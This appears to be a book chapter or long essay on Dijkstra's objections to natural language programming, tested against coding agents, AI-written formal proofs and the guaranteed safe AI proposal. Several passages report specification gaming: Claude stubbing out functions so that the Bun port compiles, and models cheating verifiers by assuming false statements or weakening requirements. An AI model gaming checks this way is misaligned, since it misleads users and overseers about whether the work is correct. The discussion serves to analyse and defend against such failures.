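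In *The threats to computing science* (EWD898), a talk in Austin in November 1984, Dijkstra compared the search for programs in almost plain English to the search for the elixir of youth. His example was COBOL, a business language whose designers, he said, had hoped to make programmers unnecessary. Fifteen years later, by his figures, 80 percent of the world's programmers were using it. An instruction such as "ADD TAX TO PRICE GIVING TOTAL" reads like English but has one exact meaning, so its writer still has to know what to add to what. He said newer systems freed users from the duty to be precise by offering an interface "too fuzzy to be precise in", which gave them an illusion of power.

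### Vibe coding and its defenders

In February 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy gave the name "vibe coding" to a style of programming that Dijkstra would have recognised as an elixir. Karpathy told a coding agent what he wanted, accepted every change without reading it and pasted error messages back in without comment. If the agent could not fix a bug, he worked around it or asked for random changes until the bug went away. He considered this acceptable for throwaway weekend projects.

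In *Vibe Coding*, the software writer Martin Fowler (2026) defines the term as building an application by prompting a language model and trying the results without looking at the code. He distinguishes it from "agentic programming", in which programmers let a model write all the code but still review it and care about its structure. Fowler recommends vibe coding mainly for disposable software with few users. The code may expose sensitive data, it may have errors the user can't see, and a request to change one part can introduce errors in another.

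Don Syme, who designed the programming language F#, goes further in *On Natural Language Programming* (2025). He argues that well-written natural language is now enough to guide computers repeatedly through tasks that people care about, and asks whether clarity should take over the authority that symbols have had. Dijkstra might have focused on the condition "well-written". He complained in EWD667 that many educated people could no longer use their own language effectively, and thought this alone should discourage believers in natural language programming.

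Syme (2025), in *What Kind of Programming is Natural Language Programming?*, adds that what critics call ambiguity is often useful generality. Someone who asks for a web page with a pale blue background leaves thousands of shades open and would be happy with most of them. Syme therefore compares such requests to constraint programming, in which people state conditions on the result and the machine finds a result that meets them.

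Haldar accepts Dijkstra's case for formal notation in programs with a clear notion of correctness, such as compilers and sorting routines, but he denies that most applications have one. Their owners find out what they want while building and testing, which is why product managers keep talking to programmers instead of handing over a document once. Van Emden made the same objection in the 1989 debate. But Dijkstra noted that incomplete requirements can still be exact in part. For example, a customer should not see another customer's invoices.

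The most direct reply to Dijkstra is Marc Brooker's *On the success of 'natural language programming'* (2025). Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, points out that people have always specified nearly all programs in natural language. A customer asks for a daily average, the programmer asks whether they want the mean or the median, and they go back and forth until both are satisfied. Coding agents can take part in this conversation. Brooker thinks critics wrongly picture a single step from a vague description to a perfect program, which makes every further round look like a failure.

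Brooker concedes that people may not notice when they need another round. He had traced a common bug in implementations of Paxos, a method for keeping several computers in agreement, to ambiguous prose in the method's description. He recommends going back to symbols where exact answers matter.

One can also defend Dijkstra on the grounds that the program is the Python or Rust code an agent produces, not the English request. That formal text is what the computer runs and what people can reason about. An agent differs from a compiler in what it starts from, though programmers who never read an agent's code sometimes compare the two because they don't read a compiler's output either. A compiler starts from a text with an exact meaning, so we can ask whether the translation preserves it. An English request often has no single meaning to preserve. The agent has to fill the gaps and then repair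 the code until it passes some tests, which, as Dijkstra said of all testing, cannot show that no bugs remain.

This defence upholds Dijkstra's view of formal texts but not his doubt that English would make instructing machines easier for people. Whether English makes it easier depends on how often agents fill gaps in the instructions wrongly and how hard those mistakes are to notice.

### One request, two programs

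MBPP, a widely used collection of small Python exercises, includes a request for a function that finds the maximum value in a list of mixed items. Here are two ways to write it:

- Program A: `max(x for x in items if isinstance(x, (int, float)))`
- Program B: `max(x for x in items if isinstance(x, int))`

Program A returns the largest number of any kind. Program B ignores fractions and returns the largest whole number.

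| List | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| 3, "pear", 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 3, "pear", 5, 7.5 | 7.5 | 5 |
| −3, True | True | True |

Both programs satisfy the request. They always return the same result on lists without fractions, so a user who tries only such lists cannot tell which one the agent wrote. The last row shows that the code also determines the output for inputs nobody asked about. Python counts the truth value True as the whole number 1, so both programs return it as the maximum.

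In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, Richter and Papadakis (2026) report that, for one exercise, Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently wrote a function that returned the largest number, while the tests expected the largest whole number. They wanted to know how often this happens. Several tools detect ambiguous requests by having a model write a program several times and asking the user a question if the programs behave differently. These tools work only if ambiguity makes the model's programs behave differently.

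Richter and Papadakis tested three models from 2025 on 378 exercises from MBPP, 164 from HumanEval and 182 from LiveCodeBench. They also used versions that other researchers had deliberately made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. Each model wrote up to ten programs per exercise. If all the programs gave the same outputs on the test inputs and all failed the original tests, the model had settled on a single wrong reading.

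This happened in 10 to 16 percent of exercises with the original MBPP descriptions, depending on the model, and in 23 to 55 percent with the altered ones. Altering the descriptions made no clear difference for LiveCodeBench, where the rate was already 18 to 32 percent. LiveCodeBench and HumanEval include examples of inputs and outputs, which partly make up for vague wording.

They then simulated a conversation of the kind Brooker describes. GPT-4.1-mini asked a question whenever its programs behaved differently from one another, and another model that knew the intended program played the user. On the ambiguous MBPP exercises, the share of correct programs rose from 36 to 51 percent, compared with 76 percent for the original descriptions. In 23 percent of the exercises, GPT-4.1-mini asked nothing because all its programs behaved in the same wrong way.

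Taking more samples would increase confidence only slowly. By the rule of three, we need about 300 identical programs to be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of further ones would differ. Richter and Papadakis estimate that this would cost $391 for the 378 MBPP exercises with Claude Sonnet 4.5. It would still show only that the model's output is consistent.

These rates probably overstate the problem for ordinary requests, because someone had deliberately removed or contradicted information. A human programmer could not have recovered the original requirement from many of these descriptions either, and newer models may guess better. But a good programmer might have noticed the gap and asked. Dijkstra's opponents in 1979 hoped for machines sensible enough to see past a literal instruction. Current models often do, but the ability to fill in obvious omissions also lets them fill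 in less obvious ones without telling anyone.

### A formal query that reads like English

One remedy is to show users an exact restatement of their request. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu and colleagues, 2025) presents Astrogator, a system that does this for Ansible. Administrators use the Ansible language to configure remote computers from one computer, the controller.

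In Ansible, "Copy a file from /path/a to /path/b" can mean copying the file within the remote computer, from the controller to the remote computer, or from the remote computer to the controller. Councilman and colleagues meant the first, but all six models they tried wrote only programs that copied from the controller. A later test of similar wording produced 60 programs, none of them correct. Asking several models would not have revealed the ambiguity, because they all interpreted the instruction the same way.

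In Astrogator, the user approves a formal query such as `move file from remote "/scratch/file.txt" to remote "/home/user/data.txt"`. The query language, like COBOL, uses English words in a fixed grammar, and the word "remote" specifies where the files are. A verifier then works out what a generated program does and checks it against the query. It uses a table of facts that users may not know, such as the names of software packages on different systems. Councilman and colleagues wrote the queries themselves but expect that a language model could propose them. The user would still have to approve each one, because only the user knows what they want.

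They tested the verifier on 1,260 programs, ten from each of six models for each of 21 tasks. They ran the programs on virtual machines, inspected those they could not run, and found that only 334 were correct. That rate reflects small and now outdated models. The verifier accepted 277 of the 334 correct programs and rejected 856 of the 926 incorrect ones. About 80 percent of the programs it accepted were correct, compared with 27 percent of all the programs.

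Of the 70 incorrect programs that the verifier accepted, 49 were for the copying task and copied from the wrong computer. They would satisfy the query if the controller happened to hold a file with the right contents. The verifier lists such assumptions so that a user can reject them, but the test left out this step. Seven other accepted programs took unwanted extra actions. For example, when the query was to create a file if it did not exist, some programs also overwrote an existing file. The query did not specify that an existing file should be left alone, although any reader would think it obvious.

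Astrogator supports Dijkstra's preference for narrow interfaces. It can check programs because its query language covers only files, packages and users. Councilman and colleagues doubt that the method would suit a general language such as Python.

### Specifications with only one meaning

Henniger, Chong and Amin (2026), in *Djinnlang*, demand more of the user. A programmer in their language, Djinnlang, writes only a specification, and a language model writes both the program and the proofs that it meets the specification, which a proof checker verifies. The model must also prove that the specification is unambiguous. If pre(x) means that x is an allowed input and q(x, o) means that the specification accepts o as the output for x, then for all x, o₁ and o₂

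pre(x) and q(x, o₁) and q(x, o₂) ⟹ o₁ = o₂.

A further proof must show that every allowed input has at least one acceptable output. Together, these proofs show that every allowed input has exactly one.

The specification for the maximum of a non-empty list of whole numbers has two lines. The result r must be in the list, and every x in the list must satisfy x ≤ r. Suppose o₁ and o₂ both satisfy the specification. Since o₂ is in the list, o₂ ≤ o₁, and since o₁ is in the list, o₁ ≤ o₂, so they are equal. If either line is missing, this proof fails and Djinnlang rejects the specification. The programmer also has to state what kind of items the list contains, which settles the question about fractions before any code exists.

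Henniger and colleagues gave specifications of three programs to two coding agents, one running Claude Fable 5.1 and the other GPT-6 Astra. Both produced programs that met all 256 proof obligations. GPT-6 Astra also produced Djinnlang's own translator, meeting all 2,106 obligations, at an estimated cost of $1,950. The table gives the lengths of its first solutions in lines.

| Task | Specification | Program | Proofs |
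|---|---|---|---|
| Solving Sudoku | 70 | 76 | 348 |
| Compressing data | 81 | 72 | 206 |
| Running a small programming language | 166 | 187 | 395 |
| Djinnlang's translator | 4,088 | 4,715 | 31,823 |

The specifications are about as long as the programs, so people who want exactly one behaviour save little writing, though they gain in other ways. Henniger and colleagues found four bugs in the translator's specification while drafting it, because some obligations could not be proved. Very different programs can also meet the same specification. After one round of optimisation, Claude's program solved a set of hard Sudoku puzzles in 0.13 seconds, while GPT-6 Astra's took 48 seconds. Claude's three programs had cost about $1,026 in total, and GPT-6 Astra's had cost $47.

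Sudoku also illustrates Syme's point about useful generality. Some grids have several solutions, and most people would accept any of them. Djinnlang's rule allowed only one, so the specification requires the solution that comes first in numerical order. Henniger and colleagues want to relax the rule for details such as the wording of error messages.

An unambiguous specification can also be wrong. One of their examples converts text to a number and returns 0 if the text is not a number. A payroll program that did this could record a mistyped salary as 0 and still be proved to meet its specification.

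### A healthcare platform whose owner cannot read the code

Most people who instruct agents in English will not write Djinnlang. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) follows a woman with no software training who used coding agents to build and run a platform that handles note-taking, scheduling and payroll for a healthcare practice. Ferris and Bonilla interviewed her twice and compared her account with six months of project records.

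She described each feature and approved a plan before the agent wrote any code. The code then had to pass tests and a review by a separate agent that had not seen the first agent's conversation. She tried the result on a private copy of the site, and nothing reached the live site without her approval. The agents had no access to real patients' data. At the start of each session, the main agent reread a rulebook of lessons from earlier mistakes.

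This worked well for anything she could see, such as a page or a booking, but less well for things she knew about only through other software. Several monitors checked that steps of the backup process had taken place, but not that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running without raising an alarm. Another report calculated its pass rate only from checks that had returned a result. If ten of 100 checks never run and the other 90 pass, the report shows 100 percent. In the worst incident, a monitor wrongly classified long-running work as failed and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the service.

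She learned to distrust the tests as well. "I don't trust a test just because it passes," she told the researchers. She had agents recreate faults on purpose to see whether the tests caught them. Ferris and Bonilla compared her accumulated checks with 84 items from public security guidance and found that they covered 69. They stress that this doesn't show the platform is secure, and a single case without a comparison cannot show how well her methods work in general.

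The case counts both for and against Dijkstra. Using English made her life easier, because she got a system that she could not have built herself. But she also had the extra work at the interface that he had predicted, mostly work on checks. The reassuring backup reports are also a fair example of what he called an illusion of power.

### What the old program supplied in the Bun port

Translating the tool Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust was a much larger project, though it seems at first to need only one sentence of English. Bun runs and packages JavaScript programs and has more than 22 million downloads a month. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how he had coding agents translate its 535,496 lines in 11 days, which he estimates would have taken three engineers a year. The agents' work cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner created Bun and now works for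 Anthropic, which owns Bun and made the model he used, an early version of Claude Fable 5.

The one sentence would be "rewrite Bun in Rust", but the specification was the old program. Agents could answer any question about what Bun should do by reading the Zig code. Bun's tests were written in a third language, so they applied unchanged to the new version, and each run made more than a million checks. Sumner also spent three hours working out with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, which produced a guide of about 600 lines. Up to 64 instances of Claude then worked at once, and two others reviewed each change for mistakes. In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely names the conditions for repeating this: an engineer who knows the code very well, extremely thorough tests and a willingness to spend a lot.

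The English instructions caused a problem even here. Sumner asked for all the parts of the program to compile, that is, to be accepted by the Rust compiler. Claude achieved this partly by putting empty placeholders in place of functions that had errors. This satisfied the request as worded, so Sumner had to change the instructions.

After the merge, the team found and fixed 19 faults that the port had introduced. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but means different things. For example, Zig's `assert` runs the calculation inside it in every version of the program, while Rust's `debug_assert!` drops the calculation from the version that users receive. One such calculation added a file to a list, so the feature that depended on it worked for developers but sometimes failed for users. Formal notation did not prevent this mistake, although a precise account of the two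 languages would have revealed it.

Andrew Kelley, who leads the Zig project, makes a sharper objection in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026). He asks why tests that had let so many bugs through in Zig should be good enough for a million lines of new code that no person had reviewed. Sumner did read a lot of the code himself, but Kelley is right that passing the tests did not show the code was correct. The tests missed the 19 new faults and had earlier let through 128 bugs that the new version fixes.

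Sumner wanted a version that was no worse than the old one and easier to keep free of memory errors, such as using memory after releasing it. This didn't require a proof of correctness. The Rust compiler rejects many of these errors, except in specially marked sections that make up about 4 percent of the new code. Rust also releases memory automatically in places where Zig programmers have to remember to do it. In one test of 2,000 builds, the old version's memory use grew to 6,745 megabytes and the new version's levelled off at 609. Kelley replies that more engineering effort would have removed such bugs in Zig too. Dijkstra preferred formal texts because their rules exclude some kinds of nonsense, and Sumner chose Rust for the same reason.

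### Which predictions failed

Dijkstra was wrong to expect that natural language programming would fail. Less than 50 years after EWD667, people had built machines that turn English into working programs. These machines were very hard to make but are easy to use for small tasks, so his gut feeling that they would be as hard to use as to make was also wrong. Contrary to his doubts, English has made programming easier for many tasks, including some that users could not have done otherwise.

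Dijkstra's guess of "a few thousand years" is harder to judge, because he was imagining a history without programming languages. In fact, people wrote formal code for some 70 years before coding agents existed, and developers trained the agents on that code. He did foresee the kind of work involved, since an agent that turns a request into Python is finding a way from ordinary language to a well-defined formal system.

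Dijkstra was right that communicating across the interface adds work and that English hides gaps from the person who writes it. A gap matters little when the user would accept most ways of filling it, or will see at once that the agent filled it badly. Gaps matter most when they concern something like whether a backup is usable, because the user may learn of the mistake only after losing data.

The remark in EWD898 needs a correction. People can be precise when using an interface that accepts English, because they can put a formula, a set of tests or half a million lines of Zig into a request. But unlike a programming language, the interface does not require them to be precise.

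## Proofs written by AI: software libraries and the proposal for guaranteed safe AI

Tests missed 19 new faults in the Bun port. A proof also covers inputs that nobody tested, and language models can now write both programs and proofs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes an October 2026 project in which Anthropic and the verification company Theorem had Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. A library is code that other programs use for common jobs, such as unpacking a compressed file. Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal, who had worked on the proofs about the small transformer, took part.

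### Turning tests into theorems

The libraries all belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing. An engineer writes a short program, called a fuzz test, that passes its input to one part of a library. Computers run this program on huge numbers of partly random inputs and report any that make it crash. Fuzzing finds many bugs, but it can only try a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. For a test that accepts up to 64 megabytes, the number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits.

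A fuzz test already contains a requirement, which someone only has to extend to every input. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved for 239 fuzz tests that the program exits normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. A memory-safety error is a read or write outside the memory a program is allowed to use, which attackers often exploit. An assertion is a check a programmer has written into the code, for example that unpacking a packed file gives back the original. The work took a few weeks.

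The proofs are about programs compiled to machine instructions for RISC-V, a processor design. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), they come to about 180 million lines of Rocq, a language for definitions and proofs that has its own proof checker. A program of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines. Because the proofs start from the compiled instructions, nobody had to rewrite the libraries in a language designed for verification, and a compiler bug can't invalidate the proofs.

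The proofs assume that the program runs in a single thread, has all its code in one file and gets a fixed amount of memory, and that the processor and the Linux operating system behave as a mathematical model describes. They don't cover faulty hardware, several threads running at once or other uses of the same library. RISC-V is also much less common than x86, the design used in most PCs and servers. Eight days after Anthropic's announcement, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a proof about a complete Linux program for x86. The proof came from a project that combines leading models with expert guidance.

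Claude also found hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One was in libexpat, a library for reading XML files, where certain inputs could overflow a buffer. To prove that an instruction stays within its memory, Claude had to consider every path to that instruction, including paths that random inputs almost never take. An attempted proof had exposed the error in IBM's compiler in the same way.

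### Twenty person-years and a few weeks

The usual comparison is with seL4, the operating system kernel that people proved correct in 2009. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, reports that people wrote 200,000 lines of proof by hand for 7,500 lines of C code. The proof took roughly 20 person-years. In its slides, NICTA (2009), the Australian research centre where the group then worked, counted 12 person-years for the proof of the kernel itself and 10 for general tools, and estimated that a team could repeat the work in six person-years.

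| | seL4 | Anthropic and Theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Code covered | 7,500 lines of C | 239 compiled test programs |
| What the proof establishes | The kernel always behaves as its specification describes | The program exits normally on every input under 64 megabytes |
| Lines of proof | 200,000 | About 180 million |
| Effort | About 20 person-years | A few weeks |

The second project proved much less about each program. The seL4 specification describes what the kernel must do in every situation, and never crashing is only one consequence. Most of Claude's proofs concern crashes and failed assertions, so an image library that rejected every file as damaged would usually meet their requirements. The proofs are still useful because people wrote these libraries to do real work, long before anyone wanted a proof about them. This reason is weaker where Claude changed the code before proving it, since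 rejecting more inputs is an easy way to stop a program from crashing.

In two cases the project proved more than the absence of crashes. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, conforms to the published standard for its format. It also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that the interpreter follows a formal description of CPython, the standard implementation. Only testing supports the match between that description and CPython itself. The team ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both, and the results agreed for 99.95 percent. The other 850 or so were known edge cases.

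Claude wrote proofs for finished programs whose programmers had not planned for them, and needed about 33 lines of proof for every machine instruction. Dijkstra predicted that leaving the proof until last would make it laborious, and the figure reflects this, although a machine now does most of that work.

### An untrusted author and a trusted checker

Dijkstra respected automatic theorem proving because a finished formal proof is a solid result. This matters more when the proof is written by a language model, which may produce convincing nonsense. For this reason, Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers writing proofs one of the best uses of such models. If a model invents a step, the checker rejects the proof and the model has to try again.

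A proof checker takes a statement and a proof, and accepts each step of the proof only if one of its fixed rules allows it, regardless of who wrote the proof or why. A model that recognised the checker, or was trying to deceive its users, would still have to supply a valid proof. A safety benchmark, by contrast, is informative only if the model behaves in the test as it does in use.

However, a model writing a proof must not be able to change what it has to prove. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg et al., 2025) lists several ways a model can cheat. It can insert a command to assume something false, from which any statement follows, or replace a difficult requirement with "true". The researchers therefore stopped models from altering the specification and searched the models' answers for known tricks. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) reports that a tool called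 Comparator is becoming the standard way to validate new proofs in Lean, another language with a proof checker. People also worry that a language model could exploit a bug in the checker.

Errors can also remain in code that the theorem doesn't cover. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a verified version of zlib and finding a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs need. The proof covered the program but assumed that the runtime was correct. This is a small instance of Fetzer's objection that no theorem guarantees what a physical machine will do. A proof about a whole compiled program also covers this kind of supporting code, but it still assumes that the operating system and the processor work correctly.

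### A sorting program that returns an empty list

No proof checker can tell whether the specification is the one people wanted. Suppose someone asks a model for a verified sorting program and specifies only that the output r must be in ascending order:

r[i] ≤ r[j] whenever i < j.

The model can answer with a program that always returns an empty list. The proof takes one line, because an empty list has no positions i and j to compare, and the checker rightly accepts the proof.

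The user can try to repair the specification by adding requirements. For the input 3, 1, 2, the results are as follows:

| Requirement added | A wrong output that is still allowed |
|---|---|
| Ascending order | The empty list |
| Every number in the output occurs in the input | The empty list |
| The output has as many numbers as the input | 1, 1, 1 |
| Each number occurs as often as in the input | None |

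The third version looks reasonable enough that a hurried reader could easily approve it. The user can test a specification by checking whether it allows outputs that are obviously right and rejects ones that are obviously wrong. Like tests of a program, these checks can reveal a fault but cannot show that the specification is right. Djinnlang, which requires a proof that every input has only one acceptable output, would reject the first three versions, but it would accept a specification of descending order even if the user wanted ascending order.

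### How often models produce verified code

Bursuc and colleagues coined the word "vericoding" for the opposite of vibe coding: a model receives a formal specification and must produce a program and a proof that the program meets it. They collected 12,504 specifications and tried nine models from 2025 on those that passed their quality checks. Each model usually had five attempts at a task and saw the checker's error messages after each failure. The main results, which leave out a large group of Lean tasks with weaker specifications, cover three languages:

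| Language | Tasks | Best single model | At least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 2,300 | 68% | 82% |
| Verus | 2,200 | 31% | 44% |
| Lean | 2,400 | 18% | 27% |

Dafny and Verus search for much of the proof automatically, and the model mainly supplies hints such as invariants. In Lean, the model has to build more of the proof itself. Verus checks programs in Rust, where numbers have a limited size, so the model must also prove that no calculation exceeds that limit. The last column matters in practice because a user can run all nine models and keep any program whose proof the checker accepts.

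The models rarely had difficulty writing a program but did have difficulty proving it correct. Longer solutions failed more often. Most tasks asked for a single function, and solutions typically took fewer than 100 lines. For one group of tasks, the researchers also supplied the English description of what the program should do, and the results were slightly worse on average.

These scores are more than a year old, and progress was already fast then. On an older benchmark, in which models add missing proof hints to finished Dafny programs, the best result rose from 68 percent in June 2024 to 89 percent for a single model and 96 percent for several together. In mathematics, a system first solved more than half of PutnamBench, a collection of formalised competition problems, around August 2025, and the company Logical Intelligence has since reported 99.4 percent. Newer benchmarks are closer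 to ordinary software work. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), for example, uses Dalek Bench, in which a model has to complete or repair Lean proofs inside an existing project.

Bursuc and colleagues also examined what the successful programs had been proved to do. They read about 120 successes, five chosen at random for each language and source of tasks. About 9 percent of the specifications were too weak, and another 15 percent were poor translations from another language. Language models had made the translations, and a model acting as judge had already compared them with the originals. In roughly one success in four, the checker had therefore accepted a valid proof of something other than what the task's original author meant. Where a specification was weak enough to allow a trivial program, the models sometimes wrote one. The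 researchers point out that such a program was a correct answer to the task as set.

VERINA, a set of 189 Lean tasks by Ye and colleagues (2025), requires models to write the specification as well. OpenAI's o4-mini, the best model they tried, wrote acceptable specifications for 51 percent of the tasks but finished proofs for only 3.6 percent. Models have since become much better at proof, where a checker can determine exactly whether each attempt is correct, but no such checker exists for whether a specification captures what somebody wanted.

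### Does cheap proof answer the objection of cost?

De Millo and colleagues were right that proofs about real programs would be long. Trustworthy Systems estimates that the seL4 proof would make a stack of paper about half a metre high. On the same scale, Claude's proofs would reach about 450 metres. Their length matters much less now that a model can write them and a checker can verify them.

Proofs that take little human labor also weaken their objection that a small change to a program can make its proof worthless, since a model can attempt the proof again after every change. *Finding bugs that frontier models miss*, on category.xyz, estimates how much labor agents could save at the blockchain company that published it. In July 2025 the company's staff spent four person-weeks on a proof that every transaction its network accepts can pay its fees. The company now thinks agents could do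 more than 95 percent of that work.

Even before language models, cost was a weaker objection to verifying the most critical software than it seemed. NICTA put the cost of the whole seL4 project at $6 million, compared with $87 million for certification at the second-highest level of an international security standard. But few programs justify spending $6 million, and verification remained rare. Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, attributes the recent enthusiasm for verification to AI coding. Agents write programs that their users don't understand, so the users need another reason to trust the programs. Verification can provide one, and the same agents make it cheaper.

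The effort needed to write a specification has fallen much less. Anthropic and Theorem avoided most of it by using requirements that engineers had already written as fuzz tests. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), by two employees of a verification company, discusses a case without such existing requirements. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had asked Claude Opus 5.5 to describe a piece of Anthropic's software in Lean, and the work led to 16 proposed fixes. Tolmach and Klaus consider this an excellent way to find bugs but deny that it shows the code is correct. Claude wrote the Lean description, and a proof about that description applies to the real code only if the two match. Tolmach and Klaus think the bottleneck has moved from proofs to specifications and models of the code.

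Experts make mistakes in specifications too. While proving seL4, its developers found about 460 bugs, about 150 of them in the specification. Testing had found 16. Proof is good at revealing a specification that demands too much, because the attempt fails and somebody has to find out why. A specification that demands too little can go unnoticed because the proof still succeeds.

Keles adds a consequence of easily produced proofs that De Millo and colleagues did not foresee. When a proof took years, people could assume that its developers were proving something nontrivial. Other experts also reviewed and built on the work, and still found bugs. Keles guesses that AI has increased the amount of "formally verified software" perhaps a thousandfold, far more than anyone can review this way. He wants people to stop using the phrase and instead state which properties they have proved of which system,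 and under which assumptions. This seems right, and the announcement about the 123 libraries mostly meets his standard.

Some obstacles to verification have little to do with writing proofs. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* notes that suitable tools are sometimes missing, and that people may not adopt verified code even when it exists. Making proofs easier to write answers the objection that they take too much work, at least for properties that people can already state, such as the absence of memory errors. The article attributes 70 percent of security vulnerabilities to these errors. Easier proof does little to solve what Dijkstra called the pleasantness problem, the question of whether a system that meets its specification is the one we want.

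### A world model, a safety specification and a verifier

A program that never crashes can still do harm. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues propose to prove limits on what an AI system does to the world outside the computer. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers in AI, are among the co-authors, as is Clark Barrett, who had helped to build Reluplex. Their proposal has three parts:

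- A world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification if the world model is accurate.

Suppose an AI system controls the drain of a rainwater tank that holds 100 litres. Once a minute it decides whether to open the drain for that minute, which removes 8 litres. The world model states that a tank with h litres will hold

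h + r − d

litres a minute later, or 0 if the result is negative. Here r is the rain, which lies between 0 and 5 litres, and d is 8 if the drain is open and 0 if it is closed. The safety specification is that h never exceeds 100.

The system might be a network far too large for a verifier such as Reluplex. In that case, the designer can put a simple rule between the network and the drain. The network controls the drain while the tank holds 95 litres or less, but above 95 the drain opens whatever the network decides. The proof then has two cases. If h is at most 95, the rain can raise it to at most 100. If h is between 95 and 100, the drain is open and h will be at most 100 + 5 − 8 = 97. A tank that starts with no more than 100 litres therefore never overflows.

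This is an invariant, like the one in Dijkstra's remainder program. The proof uses no property of the network, so it would hold even if somebody had trained the network to cause a flood. In this respect it is much stronger than any result from a safety benchmark.

The guarantee still depends on an assumption about rainfall. Dalrymple and colleagues also allow guarantees in the form of probabilities. Suppose the probability of more than 5 litres of rain in any given minute is at most one in a billion. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the probability that the tank overflows within a year is at most about one in 1,900. The proof removes the need for statistical evidence about the network, but someone still has to justify the figure of one in a billion with evidence about the weather. By the rule of three, rainfall records alone would have to cover 3 billion minutes, or about 5,700 years, without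 a single minute of more than 5 litres.

An engineer could avoid relying on the records by feeding the tank through a pipe too narrow to deliver more than 5 litres a minute. The model would then rest on well-understood physics, as long as nobody replaced the pipe and the drain never got blocked. The specification also has gaps, since it permits the system to keep the tank empty through a drought or drain it into a neighbour's cellar.

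Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each part and do not insist on the strictest. The options for the world model and the specification range from having none to having ones that experts have examined or proved sound, and those for the verifier range from ordinary testing to full proof. A developer could therefore improve one part at a time. The verifier can check each plan before the system carries it out, or check a simpler program that the system has written for the task, so it need not analyse a whole network.

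### Objections from physics and biology

Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), argues that such guarantees will not be available for the dangers that matter most. He first argues, much as Fetzer did, that a proof applies to the physical world only as far as the model fits it. A model of a tank of water can fit very well, but nobody has a comparably accurate model of an engineered virus spreading through a population.

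Dickson also stresses that even a perfect model needs to start from measurements of the actual state of the world, and no one can record the state of every cell in a body or the beliefs of every person whom a chatbot might manipulate. Small errors in the starting state can grow quickly, so a guarantee may cover only a short time. Someone also has to keep inspecting the physical system to confirm that it still matches the model, whereas a proof about software can be distributed with the software.

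The proposal addresses part of this. A world model can predict a range instead of an exact outcome, as the tank's model does with the rain, and the range can be wide enough to include whatever happens. While the system runs, a monitor can compare events with the model and hand control to a simple backup system when they don't match. In the tank, a sensor that detected more than 5 litres in a minute could open a second drain. The developers can also restrict the system to a task for which a good model exists.

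These measures work well for machines but much less well for biology or persuasion. A range wide enough to cover everything a new molecule might do in the body would include serious harm, so the verifier would have to reject nearly every molecule, including useful drugs. A monitor helps only if the harm develops slowly enough for the backup system to prevent it. Switching to the backup after an AI system has given someone dangerous instructions would be too late.

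Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who both worked on the proposal, had given a more general defence in *Provably safe systems* (2023). They argued that people will eventually have to control systems far more intelligent than themselves, and that only proof can then offer a guarantee, because no system, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. The argument is sound for whatever the theorem covers. But a very capable system would be unusually good at finding actions that the proof's model of the world leaves out, so a gap that never mattered with a weaker system might become important.

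Dickson doubted that advances in AI would make the approach work in time, because the models and measurements are harder to produce than the proofs. Later results support that distinction. Claude wrote 180 million lines of proof in a few weeks, but it started from an exact description of a processor, a device built to follow exact rules. Nobody has comparable descriptions of viruses or people.

Keles makes a related point about ordinary software. A database has a simple mathematical purpose, so people can state what makes it correct. The closer a part of a program is to its users, the more its quality depends on taste and circumstances, and he does not believe that such parts have a single notion of correctness. The requirement "do no serious harm to anyone" is at least as hard to define mathematically as a good user interface.

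A conditional guarantee can still be useful. A world model sets out what a proof assumes about the surroundings, as Dijkstra's list of machine properties did for the computer. An operator who knows that the tank is safe only up to 5 litres of rain a minute knows to measure the rainfall, and would not know to do so from the fact that the tank has never overflowed.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

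The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) put £59 million into the idea through its Safeguarded AI programme, with Dalrymple as the programme's first director. ARIA planned to build a "gatekeeper", a system that would use advanced AI to help experts write a world model and a specification for a particular task. The gatekeeper would then let another AI system act only within proven limits. ARIA looked for tasks with good existing models, such as balancing supply and demand on an electricity grid.

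The programme had three parts. The first would develop mathematical languages and software for writing world models, specifications and proofs, the second would train AI systems to write them, and the third would test the results in real applications. In late 2025 ARIA abandoned its plan to give £18 million to a single organisation for the AI part, because general-purpose models were already improving quickly at this work. It widened the part on languages and software instead. At the start of 2026 the programme was therefore mainly building tools for stating and checking what people want from AI systems, and leaving much of the proof writing to models that companies were developing anyway.

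## "Thinking" and "reasoning": human words for what language models do

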